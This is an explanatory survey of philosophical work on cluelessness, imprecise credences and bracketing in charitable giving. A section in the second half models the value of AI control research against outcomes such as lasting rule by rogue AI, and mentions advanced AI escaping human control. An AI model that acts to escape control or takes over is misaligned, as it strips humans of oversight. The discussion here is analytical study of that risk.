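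Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators estimate how many deaths of young children it prevents per dollar, and count the benefit to each child of living for another sixty years or so, but they do not count the effects on population. A child who survives adds a person to the population and may later have children, although parents may have fewer children when fewer of them die. If the population grows on balance, the resulting harm or benefit could be larger than the benefit to the child, since there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. She also mentions Emily Clough's worry that when outsiders pay for health services, governments may provide less and their citizens may stop demanding more.

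These reasons are not symmetrical, because the case for overpopulation rests on different considerations from the case for underpopulation. No plausible principle requires a credence of 1/2 whenever arguments are inconclusive. Even with a credence of exactly 1/2, the effects would cancel only if the possible harm and the possible benefit were the same size.

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases does not hold. The old woman may tell her grandchildren about the stranger who helped her, and this may make them more charitable and more sympathetic to effective altruism, the movement to use evidence to do as much good as possible. But gifts to the charities this movement recommends are Greaves's example of complex cluelessness. There is no equally plausible story in which an act of kindness makes children less kind,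 so the effects don't cancel out.

Yim is right that few acts affecting other people are entirely simple cases. But the distinction between simple and complex cases can still apply to an act's individual effects. The effects that result from a few seconds' delay in traffic come in matching pairs, while those that result from the grandchildren's characters do not. On this reading, Greaves's answer to Lenman still works for the first group of effects, but complex cluelessness extends to many more acts than she suggested.

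### What cluelessness amounts to

An orthodox Bayesian could say that a clueless donor should settle on some credences and maximise expected value like anyone else. Greaves thinks this may be correct, but she explores the alternative on which the donor's credences are imprecise and the functions in her representor disagree about which act is best. What Greaves calls the "liberal" criterion of permissibility is maximality. (Mogensen uses "the liberal rule" for E-admissibility instead.)

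Greaves doubts that the liberal criterion explains why cluelessness is so uncomfortable. If both acts are permissible, the donor seems no worse off than Buridan's ass, which in legend starved between two equally good piles of hay when it could have picked either. She prefers to say that it is indeterminate which act is permissible. But maximality can distinguish the two cases more than she allows, because a slightly larger pile of hay would settle the ass's choice, while a small bonus for one charity would not settle the donor's.

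Greaves's deeper doubt comes from everyday choices. There are good arguments on both sides, and no agreed way to weigh them, when a government decides whether to go to war or raise taxes, or when a person chooses a degree, a job or whether to have children. These choices all meet the three conditions, yet most people accept that they must use some judgement and decide. Greaves regards constant paralysis over them as close to an illness. So either donors who feel paralysed are overreacting too, or the three conditions do not explain what troubles them. This is a strong reason to distrust the feeling of cluelessness. It is a weaker reason to think that the donor's evidence favours one charity, and Mogensen's version of the argument is about evidence.

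### Bednets or wishes

Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for critically ill children. One of them, Miles Scott, spent a day in 2013 as Batman's sidekick while thousands of people lined the streets of San Francisco. An average wish costs about $7,500. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation achieves something as good as preventing a young child's death for between $757 and $3,197. Peter Singer, who uses the same comparison, thinks it obvious which charity does more good. Mogensen's argument that it is not obvious has four premises:

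1. On every reasonable probability function, the difference in expected value between the two gifts depends almost entirely on possible effects in the far future.
2. The evidence about those effects is so incomplete and mixed that a rational donor has imprecise credences about them.
3. Her representor is wide enough to include at least one function on which the gift to Make-A-Wish has higher expected value.
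4. She should prefer one gift to the other only if it has higher expected value on every function.

For a donor who cares only about the impartial good, the Against Malaria Foundation and Make-A-Wish are therefore incomparable, so she need not prefer either.

Mogensen supports the first premise by pointing to how much is at stake in human extinction. Nick Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸ is worth at least 10⁸ lives, which implies a future of at least 10¹⁶ lives. Preventing malaria deaths could affect population, the environment and the pace of invention, and each of these could very slightly raise or lower the risk of extinction. Even the effect on population is unsettled. The Gates Foundation holds that saving children's lives now will reduce the population, and many studies find that lower birth rates offset the lives saved, but others find that births fall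 by less than one for each death prevented. A larger population puts more strain on the natural world, but it may also produce more inventions.

A tiny change in extinction risk can upset the ranking of two charities. Suppose, using invented figures, that a gift to the Against Malaria Foundation saves one life, that the future will contain 10¹⁶ lives if humanity survives, and that giving there instead of to Make-A-Wish changes the risk of extinction by somewhere between −10⁻¹⁵ and +10⁻¹⁵. The long-run effect then ranges from 10 lives lost to 10 gained, and adding the life saved now makes the net effect between −9 and +11 lives. A Bayesian with precise credences who put the expected change in risk at exactly zero would get +1 and give to the Against Malaria Foundation, but Mogensen would ask what evidence singles out zero.

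If the change in risk were at most 10⁻¹⁷ either way, the net effect would run from 0.9 to 1.1 lives, and the bednets would be the better choice on every function. The ranking fails only if the representor includes functions on which the gift raises the risk by more than 10⁻¹⁶. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise, which Mogensen admits he can't prove. There is no accepted theory of how wide imprecise credences should be. One proposal is that they should cover every chance the evidence leaves open, but Joyce gave a counterexample. Suppose someone draws a coin at random from an urn in which every coin biased towards one side has a partner equally biased towards the other. The coin's chance of heads could be almost anything, but credence in heads should be exactly 1/2. Another obstacle is that people can't always know what their own evidence is.

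Mogensen relies on an intuition that the evidence here is that poor, and thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who denies it. Many people share this intuition, but it is about the general quality of the evidence. The argument depends on a judgement about changes in probability of around one in ten thousand trillion, and few people have intuitions that precise. Critics who say the range is narrower face the same difficulty, since they have no theory to rely on either.

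The fourth premise, which applies maximality, is less controversial than it looks, because E-admissibility gives the same verdict on a choice between just these two gifts. The two rules could disagree if other options were added. On a function where bednets do harm by increasing the population, paying for family planning would presumably do more good than granting a wish. If some option likewise beats Make-A-Wish on every function that favours Make-A-Wish over bednets, then Make-A-Wish is never the best option, and E-admissibility forbids it. Maximality still permits it unless a single alternative beats it on every function. Mogensen is not sure that suitable alternatives exist, since many sensible-looking programmes have had no effect or have made things worse.

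A donor might respond by funding work aimed directly at the far future, such as efforts to prevent extinction. This would suit longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, or very greatly, in judging what to do now. Mogensen doubts that it helps, because nobody can observe whether such a project has achieved its ultimate aim, and the intuitive guesses people use in place of evidence have a poor record where anyone can check them. He expects that an impartial donor will not be required to prefer these projects either. He is still inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual rankings are correct, but he knows of no decision theory that supports them while taking the far future and the depth of our uncertainty seriously.

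### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Mogensen's donor has a list of the relevant possibilities but doesn't know how likely they are. Real people also fail to think of some possibilities and have only a rough idea of others. Philosophers and economists call this unawareness. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), Richard Bradley proposes that when a rational person thinks of something new, she should keep the relations between her old opinions. For example, if she thought one explanation of a fever was three times as likely as another, she should give a third explanation some probability without changing that ratio.

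In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argue that learning of a new possibility can reasonably change how likely the old ones seem relative to each other. A doctor deciding between two illnesses who learns that one has a common mild form may now think that illness more likely than before. Steele and Stefánsson also point out that people can learn to recognise when they are likely to have missed something, so a sensible person can expect surprises without being able to say what they will be.

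In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) restates an argument he first made in a series of essays in 2025. He uses unawareness to reach a broader conclusion than Mogensen's. The argument has three premises.

According to the normative premise, we are justified in preferring act A to act B on impartial grounds only if we have reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A a higher expected value. It is not enough that A fits a good rule of thumb. Someone who thinks we may set aside the effects we are clueless about, a move called bracketing, rejects this premise.

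DiGiovanni argues that we are not justified in preferring any act to any other on the basis of its impartial consequences. His conceptual premise is that a sufficiently coarse understanding of two acts' consequences gives us no grounds for judging either one better or for judging them equally good. He thinks that any precise expected value would then be arbitrary, and so would a less formal best guess about which act is better. His empirical premise is that our understanding of the total consequences of any two acts is in fact this coarse. The argument does not affect other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion.

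Unawareness widens the ranges in a way that ordinary uncertainty does not. Suppose an act is better than its alternative by 5 units on all the possibilities anyone has considered, and these have a combined probability of 0.9. The remaining 0.1 is the probability of "something else". If the difference between the acts could be anything from −60 to +60 units in that case, the overall difference runs from 4.5 − 6 to 4.5 + 6, or from −1.5 to 10.5. The figures are invented, but the structure is DiGiovanni's. He would compare two acts only when every reasonable way of filling in the details ranks them the same way, which is maximality again.

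DiGiovanni argues that unknown considerations lack the symmetry that lets the paired stories about the old woman cancel, because discovering a new consideration should change our view of the ones still undiscovered. Someone who had never heard that advanced AI might escape human control could favour building it quickly to prevent other disasters, and would change sides on hearing of the danger. They should then wonder what else might change their mind again. The considerations found so far are also a biased sample, because people notice what interests them and what their friends discuss, and nobody knows the direction of the bias.

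DiGiovanni's argument also offers an answer to Greaves's doubt about everyday choices. He thinks we can trust an intuitive comparison when we understand how the acts produce their effects and have a record of success in similar cases. People choosing a present for a friend or a treatment for a headache meet both conditions, but he argues that people trying to improve the whole future meet neither, and have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions. This explains why paralysis seems sillier in everyday choices than in a foundation's decisions. The argument fits Greaves's larger examples less well, since a government deciding whether to go to war has a poor understanding of the effects and no reliable record.

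### Could AI safety work do harm?

DiGiovanni tests the argument on AI control, research on limiting the damage AI systems could do if they did not share their developers' aims. He sorts the long-run future into four outcomes: lasting rule by rogue AI, lasting rule by benevolent humans, lasting rule by malevolent humans, and everything else. The value of the work is the sum, across the four outcomes, of the change it makes to each outcome's probability multiplied by that outcome's value. The table gives his ranges, which he calls wild guesses. The values are on an arbitrary scale.

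| Outcome | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rule by rogue AI | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Rule by benevolent humans | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Rule by malevolent humans | whatever makes the changes sum to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Everything else | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The first range includes increases in risk because the work could backfire. Safety research might speed up the development of more capable systems, or make companies complacent about the dangers that remain. It might also draw people away from more useful projects, or affect competition between countries in ways that make a catastrophic war more likely. Even if the research prevents rule by rogue AI, the humans who take charge instead may be cruel.

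One of DiGiovanni's examples assumes that the work goes well. It lowers the chance of rule by rogue AI by 0.02 and raises the chances of the other three outcomes by 0.01, 0.001 and 0.009, in the order of the table. If the four outcomes are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the total is

(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058.

If rule by benevolent humans is worth 0.2 instead of 2, and nothing else changes, the total falls to −0.0122. Many readers will reject this reversal, because it requires a future under rogue AI to be better than one under benevolent humans.

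Another example avoids that assumption by giving the future under rogue AI a value of 0. Here the work is slightly beneficial, at +0.0005, if it lowers the chance of that future by 0.005. It is harmful, at −0.0045, if it raises that chance by 0.005 and lowers the chance of "everything else", which is worth 0.5, by the same amount. The verdict now depends on whether control research makes rule by rogue AI less likely, and researchers can gather some evidence on that.

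DiGiovanni would not average the favourable and unfavourable cases, because he thinks any weights would be arbitrary. But the model's ranges are assumptions which, like Mogensen's third premise, rest on a judgement about how little we know. Someone with good reason to exclude the unfavourable combinations could rank the work above doing nothing. DiGiovanni says only that we are "probably" clueless about every pair of acts now, and he thinks much better evidence and theories might let us compare some of them.

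## Which replies to cluelessness restore a ranking of acts, and at what cost?

A donor who wants to say that funding bednets does more good than granting wishes has to reject some premise of Mogensen's or DiGiovanni's argument, and which one she rejects affects what she should do next. If she can form a best guess about all the consequences of her gift, she should look for long-run considerations and weigh them, but she can mostly ignore those considerations if she may set aside the consequences she is clueless about.

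### Keeping a best guess

Gregory Lewis defends sharp credences in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*. He agrees that a donor should be deeply uncertain about long-run effects, but thinks she can express this by giving one number and admitting that it is fragile, meaning that further thought would probably change it. He describes simple cluelessness as uncertainty that no amount of thought will reduce. Nobody will work out which footsteps lead to a better set of future births, so we can count those effects as zero. Complex cluelessness concerns questions on which we could make some progress, such as whether economic growth in poor countries is good for the long-run future. Lewis thinks effective altruists have probably erred by carefully estimating how many child deaths a charity prevents while guessing at effects that matter far more.

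Lewis objects that, under maximality, a single function that differs from the rest can block a comparison. We usually have some idea, however rough, of which functions are more plausible, and he would weight them accordingly. He also illustrates belief inertia with a donor who is unsure whether bednets increase population. Several studies and a systematic review then find that they do, but her representor could still include a function that gives such research little weight and keeps the probability of an increase below 0.5. She could have excluded such functions at the start, but nobody knows exactly which ones to exclude, and the verdict on bednets may depend on that choice.

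His main evidence comes from forecasting. In December 2017 a forecasting website asked whether any EU country besides the United Kingdom would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. Lewis knew almost nothing about the politics of the 27 countries and answered 10%. No country scheduled one, and his Brier score was 0.02. This version of the score adds the squared errors on "yes" and "no", so a constant answer of 50% scores 0.5. He averages about 0.23 across all his forecasts, while the median forecaster on the same questions averages about 0.32. Someone with a wide enough imprecise credence could not have said that betting against a referendum at even odds was better than not betting.

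This is good evidence against being very imprecise about next year's politics, but weaker evidence about the far future, because nobody has scored a forecast about the next thousand years. Lewis replies that forecasters also have to go beyond their track records, for example when they judge how much a rumour of the president's displeasure threatens an official's job. He regards the difference as one of degree. DiGiovanni agrees, but thinks the difference is large enough to matter. He counts forecasting success as weak evidence for trusting our guesses about total consequences, and sees no principled way to weigh it against the biases that affect which considerations people notice.

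Lewis also thinks that a guess need only be slightly better than chance to decide the matter when there is nothing else to go on. But the donor also needs some idea of how large the gains and losses are. A guess that is right 55% of the time still loses 1.25 units on average if following it gains 10 units when it is right and loses 15 when it is wrong.

Another reply is to reject DiGiovanni's empirical premise. William MacAskill, among others, has suggested that we should treat the considerations we have missed as cancelling in expectation, because we don't know which way they would point. DiGiovanni answers that each new discovery breaks this symmetry. A donor who learns of an unexpected way in which an act could backfire has some reason to suspect further dangers of that kind. She also has some reason to be more optimistic about what remains, because there is one fewer bad possibility left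 to discover. It would be a coincidence if these reasons were equally strong.

A sharp Bayesian can accept all this. She can put the present balance at zero and still expect to change her mind, because if she knew which way the next discovery would shift her view on average, she would have shifted it already. However, people have already found many surprising considerations, so by DiGiovanni's reasoning the ones still missing should not balance exactly today. The donor would have to estimate which way they lean, and cancellation would then depend on the kind of best guess that Lewis defends.

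### Narrowing the range

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill took no position on whether credences may be imprecise, but denied that any plausible degree of imprecision would undermine their case for longtermism. For example, they claimed that no reasonable representor contains a function on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100 (quoted in Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, *Bracketing Cluelessness*, 2025). They admitted that this is less clear than the claim that no reasonable sharp credence implies a figure that low.

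This reply rejects Mogensen's third premise, that the donor's representor is wide enough to reverse the ranking. But the example's threshold is low. GiveWell's 2018 figures imply that bednets save roughly 0.03 to 0.13 lives per $100, so a credence function could meet the threshold and still rank the immediate benefits of bednets higher.

The larger problem is that well-meant work could do harm. Longtermists often answer that some events, such as human extinction, would lock in a good or bad future, so we can at least judge the value of those events. Kollin and colleagues reply that this does not tell us which acts make them more or less likely. They point out, following the philosopher Simon Friederich, that cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and that research on new pathogens could help someone build a biological weapon. These examples show that efforts can backfire, which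 hardly anyone denies. But to decide whether a reasonable credence function could make backfiring likely enough to reverse the verdict, we have to make the same judgement about very small probabilities that Mogensen's argument required.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill add that unawareness threatens expected value no more than ordinary uncertainty does. In both cases we lack information about what will happen but can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni replies that someone facing ordinary uncertainty can at least specify the outcomes she is trading off. An unaware person has only labels such as "something else", which cover futures of very different value. An insurer can set a price for "other causes" because past claims show how often they occur and how much they cost, but nobody has comparable records for civilisations.

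### Ruling out incomparability

Other philosophers argue that a rational person cannot regard two acts as incomparable, however poor her evidence. Caspar Hare described the central puzzle in 2010. In a version about charities, a donor regards two gifts as incomparable, and adding a dollar to either doesn't change this. A fair coin decides which gift goes in the left envelope and which in the right, and someone then adds a dollar to the left one. It seems she should choose the left envelope, since it offers the same even chance of each gift plus a dollar. Every function in her representor ranks the left envelope higher, so maximality requires her to choose it. But she also knows that, however the coin landed, she would have no preference if she looked inside the envelopes. If she should defer to what she would think with more information, she should have no preference now.

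The conflict disappears if one gift is better or the two are exactly equal. Christian Tarsney and co-authors (2025) also argue that incomparability violates plausible principles of this kind.

DiGiovanni answers that these principles provide no information about what either gift will do. At most they show that a rational donor would have some ranking of the two charities. A ranking adopted only to satisfy the principle would be as arbitrary as the sharp credences he rejects. He is right about this, so the deference argument doesn't help the donor decide where to give. It does show that cluelessness has a drawback, because anyone who follows maximality has to reject a principle of deference that looks entirely sensible.

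### Bracketing

Bracketing sets aside the effects or beneficiaries one is clueless about. It conflicts with DiGiovanni's normative premise, although he helped develop bracketing as a co-author of *Bracketing Cluelessness*. Kollin and colleagues illustrate it with a simplified version of Mogensen's choice between bednets and wishes. The beneficiaries are a child at risk of malaria, a child who wants a wish granted, and future generations, who will suffer if natural resources run out.

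| Gift | Child at risk of malaria | Child who wants a wish | Future, if resources run out | Future, if they last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

Suppose the probability that resources run out is 0.5 if the donor pays for the wish, and anything from 0.3 to 0.8 if she pays for bednets. (Kollin and colleagues use 0.3 for the wish, but then no probability function makes bednets better for the future, so their method would not set the future aside.) The wish is worth −25 for the future and −24 in total. Bednets are worth between −70 and 5 for the future and −60 to 15 in total, so neither gift is better on every function.

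Bottom-up bracketing considers the beneficiaries one at a time:

1. For each beneficiary, check whether all the functions agree on which act is better for them, or agree that the acts are equally good.
2. Set aside every beneficiary about whom the functions disagree.
3. Compare the acts by their total expected value for everyone who remains.

Here the donor sets the future aside, and bednets win by 10 to 1. Top-down bracketing considers groups instead:

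1. Find every group of beneficiaries for which the functions agree about the group's total.
2. Keep only the groups that cannot grow without losing this agreement.
3. Prefer an act if it is at least as good for every remaining group and better for at least one.

The functions agree about each child and about the two children together, but not about any group that includes the future. That leaves the pair of children as the only group, so bednets again rank first.

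The two forms can give different results. In the next example, from Kollin and colleagues, credence in a claim X ranges from 0 to 1, and the table shows what each of three people receives.

| Person | A, if X is true | A, if X is false | B, if X is true | B, if X is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Third | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

The functions disagree about which act is better for the second person and about which is better for the third. Bottom-up bracketing sets both people aside and recommends A, which is better for the first. But A produces 11 units and B produces 20, whether or not X is true. Recommending an act that is worse in every possible state violates statewise dominance. Top-down bracketing recommends B, because the functions agree about the three people taken together, and for this reason Kollin and colleagues prefer it.

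Both forms can rank acts in a cycle. In the example, credence in X again runs from 0 to 1, and there are now two people. Each entry gives the first person's payoff, then the second's.

| Act | If X is true | If X is false |
|---|---|---|
| J | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| K | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| L | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

The credence functions differ on whether J or K is better for the second person, so J beats K because it gives the first person a higher payoff. K beats L for the same reason. But L beats J, because the second person gains more from L than the first loses, whether or not X is true.

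If all three acts are available at once, Kollin and colleagues would permit any of them. The problem arises when the choices come in sequence. Suppose someone holding J can swap it for J−, a slightly worse version. If she refuses, she can swap J for K, and if she refuses that too, she can swap J for L. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take L at the last stage, so at the stage before she would take K, which beats L. Her first choice is therefore between J− and K. J− beats K, so she swaps J for J−, even though she could have kept J by refusing every swap.

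Kollin and colleagues reply that, before bracketing, she should discard any plan that would at some stage have her choose something with a lower total on every function than another plan she could carry out. Taking J− fails this test because L is better on every function. Keeping J to the end also fails. Bracketing then selects K from the two remaining plans. This prevents the loss, but she must choose K over J− even though bracketing favours J− when it compares only those two. Kollin and colleagues accept this consequence. They aren't confident that this is the best way to extend bracketing to sequences, and they suspect it may sometimes fail to recommend gathering useful information.

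Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours near-term causes, because we are generally clueless about what is good for beneficiaries in the far future and often not clueless about what is good for those alive now. This depends on what counts as a beneficiary. Suppose the beneficiaries are people. Some happy people will exist only if the donor funds bednets, and others only if she doesn't. If never existing counts as a welfare of zero, her probability functions agree on which act is better for each of these people, so she cannot set them aside, and she remains clueless about how the two groups compare. Kollin and colleagues suggest treating regions of space and time as the beneficiaries instead. The functions would probably disagree on which act is better for most distant regions, so she could set those regions aside. But Clifton has conceded elsewhere that regions of space and time don't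 seem to matter morally.

### The 2026 essay competition

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it drew 76 essays. The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, awarded three essay prizes but withheld another prize of up to $50,000. They saw some promise in the winning essays but had not significantly changed their minds. All three had already published work defending cluelessness or bracketing, so their decision is not a neutral verdict on the argument.

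The main example in Elliott Thornley's first-prize entry is a donor whose credence in some claim ranges from below 0.01 to above 0.99. She can take a bet that saves 100 lives if the claim is true, take a bet that saves 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. Each bet saves fewer than one life in expectation on at least one of the probability functions that represent her credence, so DiGiovanni's normative premise gives her no justification for preferring either bet to saving one life for certain. Thornley finds this implausible because, on every one of those functions, one of the bets saves at least 50 lives in expectation.

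Thornley also argues that DiGiovanni's conclusion does not follow even if the premises are true. Tossing a coin to choose between the bets is worth 50 lives on every function, so even maximality favours the toss over the sure life. Under standard assumptions, any act that no function ranks highest is likewise worse than some lottery. Thornley thinks many real acts are like this. For giving exactly $5 to Make-A-Wish to be an exception, some function would have to rank it above giving $4.99 or $5.01, and he doubts that reflection on present evidence could support that ranking. Commenters objected that the same test seems to exclude almost any sum given to any charity. They also noted that if a cent makes no difference, the three gifts tie, and an act that ties for best is not worse than anything.

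Thornley recommends choosing an act that is uniquely best on some function, such as the one the donor would report if forced to state numbers. In practice this is close to Lewis's best guess, but being uniquely best on one function shows only that her act is permissible, and someone else may permissibly do the opposite. Clifton calls this "a very thin form of support". Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be uniquely best on one function but terrible on another, on which leaving to campaign for a pause is better. He also doubts that the donor must prefer the coin toss, because she knows that once the coin lands she will no longer prefer the selected bet to the sure life. This is Hare's puzzle again, and avoiding it would mean giving up part of maximality.

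Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, would replace maximality with degrees of justification. Suppose an act's expected effect runs from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing a lifetime of it for a whole group. Maximality permits doing nothing, but a tiny piece of evidence that removed the nanosecond would make the act required. Vinding thinks such evidence should make only a small difference. As an example of a graded measure, he offers

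(midpoint of A's range − midpoint of B's range) ÷ (half the width of A's range + half the width of B's).

In the earlier illustration of unawareness, an act's advantage ranged from −1.5 to 10.5. If the alternative is worth exactly 0, the measure is 4.5 ÷ 6, or 0.75 in the act's favour. But the illustration assumed that unknown effects could be anywhere from −60 to +60. If they could be anywhere from −150 to +60, the advantage would range from −10.5 to 10.5 and the measure would be zero. Clifton's main worry is that the ends of such ranges are too vague for us to say even which act the measure favours.

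Adding the same background effects to both acts can also reverse the formula's ranking. Suppose A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1 on four functions, and B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. A's midpoint is 0 and B's is −1, so A ranks higher. Add an unrelated event worth −1, −1, 1 and 1, and A's values become 0, −2, 0 and 0, while B's become −1, −1, 1 and −1. A's midpoint is now −1 and B's is 0, so B ranks higher. Vinding replies that this may be acceptable in a comparison of expectations, and that other graded measures are possible. Clifton suggests using the midpoint of the differences between the acts, which would avoid the reversal but can rank acts in a circle.

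An anonymous author, writing as Impartial Partially, shared second prize for a defence of bottom-up bracketing. On this view, altruistic reasons come from individual people. In the three-person case, the first person has a complaint if the donor chooses B, while neither of the others has a settled complaint about either act. The donor should therefore choose A, and the author gives up statewise dominance. Mogensen questions whether A harms nobody. Suppose we call whoever would receive 20 under B "Twiggy". Twiggy receives nothing under A, whether or not X is true, so A is certainly worse for her, and the verdict then depends on how we pick people out.

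The essay also responds to DiGiovanni's doubt about whether bracketing's verdicts are as morally urgent as they would be if the effects it sets aside cancelled out, given that he still cares about those effects. The author replies that a coin toss between an enormous benefit and an equally enormous harm also involves effects that matter, yet nobody thinks the toss weakens the case for also saving a life. DiGiovanni said that the essay made him more favourable to the bottom-up form of bracketing, though he would apply it to moments of people's lives instead of whole lives. He still doubts that it would guide a real donor, because bednets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, with an unclear balance. The author accepts that some cases may be like this, and thinks that an impartial altruist should then favour neither act.
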